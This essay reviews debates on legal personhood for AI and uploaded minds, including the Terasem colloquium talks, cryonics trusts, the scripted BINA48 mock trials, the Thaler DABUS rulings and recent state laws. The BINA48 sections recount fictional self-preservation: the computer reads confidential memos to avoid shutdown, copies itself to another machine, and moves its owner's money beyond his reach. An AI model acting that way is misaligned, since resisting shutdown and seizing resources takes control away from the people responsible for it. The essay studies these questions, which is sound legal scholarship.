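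The formal description came from David Koepsell, a philosopher and lawyer who had spoken in Florida in 2007. Koepsell (2008) holds that in human beings a person emerges from biological functions, but that other foundations are possible. A person needs the capacity for reason and cognition. His example of something that is not a person is Islam, which has rules but cannot think or intend anything. He was proposing a research project and had no finished description for DuCharme to use.

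The list's main advantage is that its features and weights are stated openly, so people can see which ones they disagree about. DuCharme expected that American states would adopt a test like this only after some entity had said "I'm a person". He expected them to do so one by one, as happened with votes for women, so for a while a being might be a person in Wyoming but not in Florida.

### Companies and second-class persons

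Corporate personhood had the advantage of already existing in law. In her 2007 lecture, Rothblatt ranked its versions on a pain scale like those used in hospitals. Hardly anyone minds that a company can own property, sue and be sued. Many people are angry when a company claims free speech, and even the keenest defenders of corporate personhood do not want companies to vote, which she rated ten. Rothblatt thought that a transbeman with this limited status would be less resentful than one with no rights. Anyone it harmed would know whom to sue, and a court could take away its charter, "effectively killing it". However, a clever machine could use its corporate status to buy other companies, and its makers might take wild risks if they could escape liability.

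Rothblatt used Frankenstein to explain the liability problem. If Victor Frankenstein makes the monster on his own, its victims can sue him, and the monster might sue him too, for wrongful parenting. If he makes it as an employee of "FrankenCorp", the company generally has to pay instead. The example conflates two protections. A company that builds a dangerous machine already protects its shareholders from liability, whether or not the machine is a person. Making the machine a person adds a second protection, because the company's lawyers can then blame the machine. Victor would also be less safe than Rothblatt suggested, since employees are usually liable for their own wrongs. She allowed for exceptions and did not call corporate personhood simply good or bad.

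Gene Natale, a former prosecutor who taught law in Florida and had acted as judge in Terasem's mock trials, drafted a legal status specifically for machines. He presented his Model Code for Artificial Persons at the December 2008 meeting, and Anissimov's report seems to be the only public record of it. The code covered any mechanical or partly biological being with an artificial brain capable of human intelligence. Such beings would receive an education and answer for their acts, as far as their abilities allowed. After their initial development, nobody could reprogram them except to repair or preserve them, and nobody could join their brains to other brains without legal permission. They could do any lawful work apart from policing and combat, where they could only advise. They would have all the rights of human beings except the rights to bear arms, vote, hold public office and reproduce.

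Natale did not think humanity would accept artificial persons with those four rights. Members of the audience objected, and the debate was cut short to make room for the next speaker. Anissimov does not record their objections, but one is obvious. If Ruth came back as software, she would lose her vote under the code, even if she was the same person in every other respect. The best argument for the restriction is the risk of mass copying before an election, but Rothblatt's rule of one vote for all copies would address that risk and let Ruth keep her vote. Earlier in the same talk, Natale had called for a Cyborg Bill of Rights that would let robots reproduce, which is hard to reconcile with the code.

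### Arguments from law and practice

In a 2007 talk in Florida, Max More looked for a basis for rights that people with different beliefs could accept. More (2008) wanted legal status to depend on having enough of the elements of personhood, which include memories, desires, dispositions, ideals and long-term projects. But he did not think a list of traits could settle anyone's rights, because he considered granting rights a moral decision, not a factual finding. He based that decision on contractarianism, the theory that the right rules are the ones people would agree to under fair conditions. The parties would have to understand what makes someone a person, and none could threaten or dominate another. They would weigh the benefits and burdens for everyone, including whoever had to look after the new person. They might also agree on a smaller set of rights for what he called "partials", software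 agents with only some of their owner's abilities.

More liked this method because it requires no belief in souls or natural rights. The difficulty is deciding who takes part in the agreement. He said that everybody can, so nobody may exclude people with green skin. But the agreement was supposed to settle whether a particular program is somebody. The program's interests count from the start if it takes part, but if it is left out, the others can agree to own it.

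Calverley began with the way courts explain behaviour, which is that people have beliefs and desires, form intentions, and act on them with some skill and awareness of what they are doing. He argued that a machine that acted in this way could, in theory, be a legal person. He relied on Solum's *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992). Solum had asked for the "cash value" of philosophical doubts about AI, and suspected that judges and juries would have little patience with the argument that a machine's intentions are not real. Calverley agreed that in most cases a court would look at what the machine did, whether or not it felt anything.

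Calverley was more cautious about autonomy. Computer scientists may call a device autonomous because it faithfully carries out its user's preferences, or because it has some discretion when it negotiates with other programs. Calverley preferred a stronger sense, in which an agent can change its own capabilities and what it wants. He thought even this would not be enough by itself, but that together with intentional action it could make a machine "something more than property", though he did not say what. His examples from the law of slavery help to explain his caution. An English court ruled in *Somerset's case* that an enslaved man brought to England could not be kept as a slave, because English law made no provision for slavery. In *Dred Scott*, the US Supreme Court denied Scott, a black man, constitutional protection because it believed the Constitution's framers had not counted black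 people as persons. The judges knew that Scott was human but still denied him protection, and a machine that passed a philosopher's test would likewise have none until the law adopted the test.

Elizabeth McClellan took the argument furthest, in her talk on the island in December 2010. She found no real barrier in the concept of a legal person, since a British court had been willing to treat a family's idol as one in 1925. She then looked for the closest precedent among corporations, which are groups of human beings; ships, which are persons only by a legal fiction that lets courts reach their owners; and animals, which are property. She thought that a computer that went to court to protect its own existence would resemble a human adult more than any of these. O'Keefe (2018) later reached a similar view of the corporate comparison in *On the (in)applicability of corporate rights cases to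 digital minds*.

She therefore went through the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The most important rights were life and liberty, which for a conscious computer meant continued consciousness, no unpaid servitude to the owner of its hardware and no experiments that amount to torture. She thought property and privacy rights would be easy to extend to a machine, but marriage and nationality would be much harder. The right to education would let it study but need not include a place in a classroom of children. Voting would require a good deal of evidence that conscious computers behave responsibly and, in the United States, almost certainly a constitutional amendment. She recommended starting with computers that do not claim to be conscious and giving them just enough legal status to act as agents or trustees.

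McClellan wanted to test whether a computer understood its duties before giving it human rights. She thought it almost impossible to program a machine to give sensible answers to every ethical dilemma, so good answers would be strong evidence. This was reasonable in 2010, but language models now answer such questions fluently, and whether they are conscious is still unsettled. Hubbard (2011), in *Do Androids Dream?*, proposed a more demanding test outside the colloquium. Besides complex thought and communication, he required a sense of self, a concern for carrying out a life plan, and the ability to live with others on the basis of mutual self-interest. A life plan is harder to fake than a good answer because the machine has to act on it for months or years.

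### Trusts and death certificates

Lawyers for cryonics patients had a narrower problem. Their clients had certainly been persons, and wanted to have their money and names when they were revived. At the first colloquium, in 2005, the estate lawyer John Dedon proposed a trust run with the help of a "trust protector". According to Dedon (2006), the protector could almost rewrite the trust, but could pay money only to limited groups, such as descendants. The trust also had to cover the possibility that revival would prove impossible.

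In 2008, Dedon (2009) offered four arguments for giving people in biostasis legal rights:

- The dead can already decide who gets their property, so people who may come back should have at least that right.
- The Supreme Court's abortion decisions protected private choices about the meaning of life.
- Children conceived from a dead parent's frozen sperm can inherit.
- The definition of death has changed before, from the end of breathing to the end of brain function, and could change again.

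The second argument no longer holds, because the Supreme Court overruled those decisions in 2022. The third proves less than Dedon needed, because a child who inherits is a different person from the parent. Sega (2006), a lawyer who spoke at the first colloquium, had concluded that the law would probably treat a revived person as an heir of the deceased.

In December 2009, the law student Igor Levenberg explained on the island the main obstacle to a trust for a frozen person. A trust normally needs an identifiable beneficiary, and a dead person cannot be one. His paper *Reasoning from the Unborn to the Undead* (Levenberg, 2011) drew on a Tennessee divorce case in which the court held that frozen embryos were neither persons nor property, but deserved special respect for their potential for human life. Levenberg wanted judges to put frozen people in the same category, so that a patient could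 be the only beneficiary of a trust. He thought they were more likely to treat the revived person like a child not yet conceived. A court would then appoint someone to defend that future person's interest, but the trust would need another beneficiary in the meantime. Opponents would object that nobody has ever been revived, but Levenberg pointed out that trust law had long presumed that a woman of eighty can have children.

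Actual trusts look much like his second version. The cryonics site Biostasis describes a standard arrangement in which an interim beneficiary, preferably the cryonics organisation, stands in until the patient is revived. But Bloomberg Government's *Rich People Freeze Themselves, and Fortunes, for Future Revival* describes a lawyer who names only the revived person as beneficiary, regards that person as legally different from the client, and asks for at least $500,000.

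In a 2008 talk in Florida, Terasem's legal researcher, Loraine Rhodes, proposed one death certificate for "irreversible" cessation of life and another for "reversible" cessation (Rhodes 2009). Patients would keep their Social Security numbers in suspension and receive a certificate of revival. Deliberately ruining someone's preservation, which Rhodes called "cryonicide", would be first-degree murder. Patients would have to count as dead for one purpose and alive for another, since cryonics organisations receive their bodies as anatomical gifts. The "reversible" certificate would depend on what patients had arranged before they died, because no doctor can yet say that the condition is reversible.

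None of these devices requires anyone to decide whether software can be a person, but a trustee would need that decision if a program built from a mindfile asked for the money. The trust protector or, in the Chamberlains' plan, a cybertwin would have to decide whether the program was the revived person named in the trust.

### Where the answers part

The speakers' deepest disagreement was about consciousness. Rothblatt wanted someone to demonstrate it before the law acted. More also insisted on the right internal states. He rejected the Turing test because it measures only behaviour, and because a judge might mistake someone with Asperger's syndrome for a bot. Calverley expected courts to manage without settling whether a digital being was conscious. McClellan would let the computer make its claim and let a judge or jury decide whether to believe it.

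They also differed on how many rights should come with the status. Rivard (2007), in a 2006 talk in Florida, considered whether self-aware machines might deserve the same or very similar constitutional rights as human beings. Natale withheld four rights, and McClellan treated personhood as a series of levels that a machine might move up through. Rothblatt trusted judges and psychologists to decide which beings qualified, and she welcomed the fifty states trying different rules. DuCharme wanted state legislatures to decide, and McClellan thought public opinion would determine what legislatures did. More's ideal negotiators do not exist, so real officials would have to guess what such negotiators would agree to.

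A program that merely says it wants rights is far easier to make now than when these talks took place, since one line of instructions can make a chatbot plead for its life. Wendell Wallach, a bioethicist at Yale, asked the 2008 meeting what criteria people should use if a robot begged them not to turn it off. A plea alone cannot be enough, which rules out Rothblatt's slogan as a test, though not her full procedure. More's test excludes a program that merely pleads in principle, but gives a court no method for examining the program's inner workings. Calverley's test excludes a program that pleads on instruction and does nothing else to keep itself running, because that program has shown no desire to go on. A program that consistently acted on such a desire would pass, but the court would still not know whether it felt anything.

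A person in a coma makes no claims and forms no intentions, so the patient would not count as a person under tests based on ability. More's contract correctly counts them as one, because anyone might fall into a coma and would want protection. The other tests are acceptable only if every living human being automatically remains a person and the tests serve to admit others. This is a problem for Terasem, because a human being and a machine with the same abilities would then be treated differently based on what they are made of, a distinction Rothblatt wanted to abolish.

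A maker could also use the machine's legal status to escape liability. Under Natale's code the machine answers for its own acts, but Anissimov describes no source of money for it to pay its victims. If a court shut it down, the maker could start a copy the next day. Rothblatt's condition that a court must be able to punish the machine would help if the machine had assets of its own to lose. A simpler solution is to keep the maker liable as well, even when the machine is a legal person, much as an employer is liable alongside an employee.

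With these repairs, McClellan's approach is the strongest, because it allows rights to be granted one at a time and on different evidence. Natale's restrictions could serve as a first stage, but his code gives a machine no way to outgrow them. Calverley's test is good enough for owning property or signing contracts, where what matters is whether the machine keeps its obligations. But a right not to be switched off is meant to protect someone who has something to lose, so a court would have to ask whether the machine is conscious. Neither Rothblatt's interviews nor More's account of internal states gives the court a reliable way to find out.

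## The BINA48 mock trials and what real law has done since

Between 2003 and 2006, before Terasem's speakers compared tests, its lawyers staged three mock hearings about BINA48 in front of judges. BINA48 was then a fictional conscious computer and later became a robot head. The computer sued its owner in the first two hearings, and the owner sued the computer in the third.

### San Francisco, 2003

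The first hearing took place on 16 September 2003 at the International Bar Association's conference. According to the Law Gazette, the session's premise was that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2020. In the script, the Exabit Corporation had built BINA48 to replace its customer-service phone staff and trained it to empathise with callers. BINA48 learned from confidential memos that the company planned to shut it down and reuse its parts, so it emailed several lawyers to ask them to save its life. It offered to pay them out of its earnings as an online researcher.

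Martine Rothblatt, acting as BINA48's lawyer, asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would keep the computer running until a full trial. She first had to show that BINA48 had standing, meaning it was entitled to bring a case. She claimed battery, deliberate infliction of emotional distress and cruelty to animals, and she cited California's rules on patients who depend on life support. Her best argument, in the summary by Rothblatt and colleagues, was that no payment could make up for the loss of BINA48's awareness, whereas a delay would barely hurt Exabit, since the computer was still doing its job.

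Soskis reports in *Man and the Machines* that Marc Bernstein, who argued for the company, was willing to grant some protection to a truly conscious computer. But he objected that Rothblatt had assumed what she needed to prove. He said she had shown that BINA48 could simulate consciousness, perhaps better than many telephone operators, and that a simulation was still property. Bernstein also argued that no legislature had given computers standing and that nobody can commit battery against a thing without nerves. The point about nerves is weak, because a surgeon who operates without consent commits battery even if the patient is unconscious and feels nothing.

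Throughout the trial, an actress playing BINA48's hologram sat beside Rothblatt and reacted to the arguments with hope or terror. The audience served as the jury and sided overwhelmingly with BINA48, but Joseph McMenamin, the lawyer playing the judge, overruled them. He refused the injunction because he doubted that a court could create standing without the legislature, but he put his ruling on hold so that BINA48 could stay switched on during an appeal. A real judge would have needed a separate order for that, because suspending the refusal would not have prohibited Exabit from disconnecting BINA48 immediately.

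### *BINA48 v. Exabit*, 2005

The sequel was part of the first colloquium in Florida, on 10 December 2005. In the script, the California courts had turned down BINA48's appeals. After BINA48 learned from internet phone calls that Exabit was about to shut it down, it had moved its programs and memory to a second company computer in Florida. It had also worked harder and raised its savings from $10,000 to $88,000. The move to Florida let Rothblatt take the case to federal court, which can hear disputes between citizens of different states.

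Rothblatt now relied on the US Constitution. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery, and the Fourteenth makes citizens of people born in the United States and guarantees every person due process. She argued that BINA48 had been born in the country, and that being born in software mattered no more than being conceived in a laboratory or living with a mechanical heart. In her view, the test was whether it thought and felt like a person.

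Susan Fonseca-Klein, a San Francisco lawyer who had co-founded a group devoted to ending involuntary death, defended Exabit. In Fonseca-Klein (2006), the company's strongest point is that no court or statute had ever treated a computer as a person or citizen, and the two amendments protect only persons and citizens. She also asked where BINA48 was, since its lawyer wanted to stop Exabit from disconnecting the hardware in California but said that the program had moved to Florida. If it had, switching off the California machine would not have harmed it, although Exabit owned the Florida machine too. The plaintiff also said that Terasem and three of its members had incorporated BINA48 under Florida law. That would have created a company able to sue, but Exabit would still have owned the computer.

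The two judges disagreed. David Silverman, a real county judge, would have denied standing. He thought BINA48 could not expect to win in court without "a change in the consciousness of flesh and blood voting people". Anthony Dutton, a business lawyer, would have granted the injunction because he could not rule out that BINA48 was a conscious person. He would have let Exabit return to ask for a temporary shut-off if the computer broke the law or deliberately harmed the business. The formal result was a denial, and the question went to an appeal court.

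Dutton's caution makes sense when one mistake is permanent and the other wastes some electricity, but switching off a computer need not be permanent, because its contents can be saved and restarted. Rothblatt considered a mind still alive if someone could restart it. On that view, Exabit could have switched BINA48 off without killing it, as long as the company kept a complete copy. The real threat was the plan to alter BINA48's hardware and software until the personality was gone. An order to preserve a copy would have protected BINA48 from that at little expense, but neither judge proposed one.

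### *Fairfax v. BINA48*, 2006

The third case reversed the parties' roles. Fonseca-Klein gives the agreed facts in *Charlie Fairfax v. BINA48, (MD Ala. 2006)*. Fairfax, a veteran from Alabama, had lost his right arm in a war and used a brain implant to replace some of the arm's functions. In 2004 he bought BINA48, and with its help he spent six months playing EverQuest, an online role-playing game. He sold his 200,000 points for $10 million. In March 2006 he threatened to unplug the computer. BINA48 moved the money to an account he could not reach, then moved itself to online storage. Fairfax sued it for breach of contract.

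Will Rosellini, who had a law degree and was studying neuroscience, spoke for Fairfax. The main legal issue in Rosellini (2007) is whether BINA48 had enough contact with Alabama for a court there to hear a case against it. He had a good case, since BINA48 had helped win the money in Alabama and had taken it from someone who lived there. His larger difficulty was establishing that a person can sue a machine.

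Fonseca-Klein had changed sides and now represented the computer. She argued in her brief that Alabama law no more allows an owner to sue his software than his pet hamster, and that Fairfax and BINA48 had never made a contract anyway (Fonseca-Klein, 2007). Her best argument was that Fairfax could not sue BINA48 if it was property, and that if it was a legal entity, he had kept it as a slave, without wages and under threat of death, and had no business asking a court for fairness. She added that courts which had twice refused to hear BINA48 as a plaintiff should not now force it to appear as a defendant.

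Gene Natale, the judge, did not want to leave Fairfax without a remedy. Alabama's tax code defines a person to include "any other entity of any kind", and he reasoned that if the state could sue BINA48 for taxes, others could sue it too. But he could not tell whether BINA48 was conscious, or competent to help with its own defence (Natale, 2007), so he appointed three experts in artificial intelligence to examine it and report to a hearing. If it failed either test, he would dismiss the case. If it passed both, it would be a "quasi-person" for this lawsuit only, able to bring its own claims and obliged to answer Fairfax's.

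The order gives BINA48 a reason to fail the examination, because a defendant found not to be conscious escapes the suit and the money stays where it is. It also requires more than the law usually does. Companies can be sued though they are not conscious, and when a human defendant is incompetent, a court appoints someone to act for them and the case continues. Fairfax's simplest course was to claim the money directly. If BINA48 was his property, so was anything it held, and a judge could have ordered whoever ran the account to hand over the $10 million. Natale came close to this when he mentioned jurisdiction based on a defendant's property. Consciousness would then have mattered only for BINA48's counterclaim that Fairfax had enslaved it.

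Natale's decision is dated 10 December 2006, but the anthropologist Abou Farman, who was in the audience, gives the date as 10 December 2007. Farman also remembers a different ending, in which the judge pronounced BINA48 a juridical person with autonomy and awareness, and the audience cheered. He may have seen the follow-up hearing that Natale had ordered. He describes testimony from experts, including the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, with no plaintiff or defendant present. Two of the witnesses he names, William Sims Bainbridge and Max More, spoke at the 2007 colloquium. But he calls it the third mock trial, which fits 2006 better.

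### What a staged case can test

The hearings identified the legal doctrines that a real case would involve. In all three, the two sides argued about whether the computer could be in court at all before they argued about what anyone owed it. A lawyer with a real client of this kind would have to start with the same question. The trials also showed how much the answer depends on which side the lawyer represents. Fonseca-Klein argued for the company one year and the computer the next, and both times she relied on the fact that no law recognised BINA48 as a person.

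The mock trials could not show that such a computer is possible, because their script assumed it was. The cast list for the 2005 trial describes BINA48 as having consciousness, beliefs and feelings, as any human being does. Bernstein made the same objection, and nobody on Terasem's side answered it. In San Francisco, an audience of conference-goers sided with BINA48 after hearing a moving story and seeing an actress play her. Their vote does not show that people would side with a real machine. Natale's order is the most realistic moment in the series because he refused to accept the script's premise.

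Farman sees the trials as part of what he calls the project of convergence, the attempt to make mind, living matter and machinery into one continuous thing that engineers can work on. He compares them with arguments over embryos and brain death, which are also about when a person begins or ends. In his view, Terasem and the cryonics movement produce an "ethos of suspension" in which people already look after the stored bodies and files of future persons as if they were patients, though those persons have not yet arrived. He noticed that while the audience cheered for BINA48, nobody seemed concerned about the wounded veteran.

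That observation is perceptive, and it applies to the script as much as to the audience. Fairfax was a disabled man whose assistant had taken his money, yet the story made him the villain. But Farman's reading leaves out much of the legal argument. McMenamin and Silverman both refused to recognise BINA48, and Natale's written decision reserved the question. The lawyers Terasem invited were much less ready than its members to treat a machine as a person.

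### State laws against AI personhood

Silverman had said that voters would have to act first, but state legislatures have since passed laws against AI personhood. In 2022 Idaho passed a law denying personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". North Dakota excluded the same categories from its definition of a person in 2023. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, land, bodies of water, plants, weather and astronomical objects.

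As the lists suggest, AI was included but was not the sponsors' main worry. Campaigners in several countries had won legal rights for rivers, and some people in Utah wanted the same for the shrinking Great Salt Lake.

A real BINA48 would almost certainly lose in these states' courts at the first step. Software made from a dead person's mindfile would probably lose too, because none of the three laws makes an exception for it. A claim under the Thirteenth Amendment to the federal Constitution would still be possible, because a state cannot narrow the amendment, but a judge would have to accept that it covers machines. The state laws may also still allow software to act through a company. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law already lets people set up a limited liability company, put software in control of it and then withdraw. The software would then act through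 a legal person without being one itself.

Newer bills go further. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying, owning property or serving as company directors. It would also hold the humans who develop, own or use them responsible for any harm. A Missouri bill from the same year is similar, and Oklahoma Representative Cody Maynard filed a bill against AI personhood for the 2026 session. Holding humans responsible is sensible whatever one thinks of machine minds. Declaring AI systems nonsentient is stranger, because a legislature can decide how courts must treat a machine but not whether it feels anything. DuCharme correctly forecast that states would take up digital personhood one by one, but expected them to move toward recognizing it, and so far they have moved against it.

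### Stephen Thaler's machines

The nearest thing to a real BINA48 case came from Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist from Missouri who spoke at Terasem Island in 2016. Two years later he began filing patent applications for a food container and a flashing emergency light, naming his AI system DABUS as the sole inventor. He also tried to register the copyright in a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, listing another of his systems as the author.

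Thaler lost nearly everywhere. In 2022 the US appeals court for patent cases held that an inventor must be an "individual", which in the Patent Act means a human being, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal the next year. The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in December 2023. An Australian judge had accepted DABUS as an inventor in 2021, but a larger bench reversed this within a year. South Africa did grant a patent, though its patent office does not examine applications in depth. Germany's highest civil court required a human inventor in 2024 but let Thaler list himself as the person who had prompted DABUS to produce the invention.

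The copyright case lasted longest. In March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The judges based this on other provisions of the statute that don't make sense for a machine. Copyright belongs first to the author, so the author must be able to own property. It usually lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, can pass to a widow or children, and can depend on where the author lives. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court refused to take the case, which leaves the ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning.

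These decisions are narrower than they may look. Thaler wanted the patents and the copyright for himself, as the machines' owner, and did not ask any court to free them. Fonseca-Klein's complaint about Fairfax fits him rather well, because he wanted DABUS to be treated as a person when it invented but as a thing when the patent was granted. As Calverley had expected, the courts decided only what a word in a statute meant. They did not need to decide whether a machine could think, and the US patent judges expressly set aside the question of what rights an AI system might have.

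### A company's status or a human being's

Legal scholars now debate the options that Rothblatt ranked in 2007. In a 2025 paper, Heather Alexander, Jonathan Simon and Frédéric Pinard compare three ways to treat future AI systems and ask which would keep the law most consistent in the long run. The law could keep treating them all as objects. It could create a fictional person for an advanced system, as it does for a company, with rights that legislators may limit or withdraw. Or it could give the system a legal identity of its own, with the rights that governments may not take from human beings, such as the rights to life, due process and freedom from slavery.

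They conclude tentatively that legal identity may be best for at least some advanced systems, while treating AI as an object was adequate for every system that existed in 2025. They argue that the company model would solve some problems but create others, and would not last. Rothblatt had seen part of the difficulty when she pointed out that a court could kill a corporate machine by taking away its charter, which is poor protection if the machine has interests of its own.

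Others would give AI systems fewer rights or none. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in 2017 that legal personality for machines would mostly help humans escape liability and leave victims with nobody worth suing. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein favour a middle course, in which AI systems could own property, make contracts and sue. They argue that this would make humans safer, because a system with something to lose and a lawful way to pursue its goals has less reason to fight people.

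Consistency seems too weak a basis for the strongest rights, because a legal system could be consistent and still give a right to life to something that has no life to lose. Such a right would also make it harder to shut down a dangerous system quickly, a need Dutton had tried to meet with his temporary shut-off. Legal identity also requires a distinct individual, so Alexander, Simon and Pinard restrict their proposal to individuated systems. But individuals are hard to count when software can move from California to Florida and leave a copy behind.

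The danger that Bryson, Diamantis and Grant describe is a strong reason to refuse a machine legal status when a company wants to use that status to avoid liability, and the sponsors of the Ohio bill evidently share the concern. It is a weaker reply to Rothblatt's claim, made for BINA48, that the computer itself would be wronged. Someone who believed that could hold humans fully liable for what machines do and still think the machines deserved protection.

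### Whether anyone in the law was listening

Anissimov reported in 2008 that the colloquium was meant to advance the law, in particular by basing personhood on intelligence and values instead of physical material. There is no evidence that it did so. No court or legislature is known to have cited a Terasem paper. The rulings against Thaler rest on statutes and earlier cases, and the state laws grew largely out of a dispute about lakes and rivers.

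Terasem's influence on legal scholars is harder to rule out, but similar ideas are weak evidence of it. In *Endowed by Their Creator?*, Boyle (2016) imagines a computer called Hal that contacts the FBI, complains that it has been kidnapped, and petitions for release, citing the Thirteenth and Fourteenth Amendments. Rothblatt had used both amendments to argue for BINA48 in 2005. But Lawrence Solum had already discussed an AI that invokes the Thirteenth Amendment in a 1992 article, so later writers could have thought of it without Terasem. Hubbard likewise starts from a computer that asks to be treated as a person and not as property, a plot long familiar from science fiction.

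It is easier to trace what Terasem borrowed from legal scholarship than the reverse. Natale cites Calverley and an earlier law-review article on constitutional personhood, and in a database search he found 999 law-review articles that mentioned artificial intelligence, 46 of them from that year. Terasem was joining a discussion that lawyers had already begun. It added a client with a name and a story, which attracted some attention outside the movement. The Law Gazette covered the 2003 hearing, and Soskis used it to open a long article in the magazine *Legal Affairs*.

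Soskis also gives a likely reason the attention led no further. Christopher Stone, the law professor who asked in 1972 whether trees should have standing, pointed out that societies have rarely granted rights in the abstract and usually waited for a case that someone had to decide. Thaler got his answers because officials had rejected his applications. Terasem had only a scripted case, and no judge outside its own meetings ever had to rule on it.
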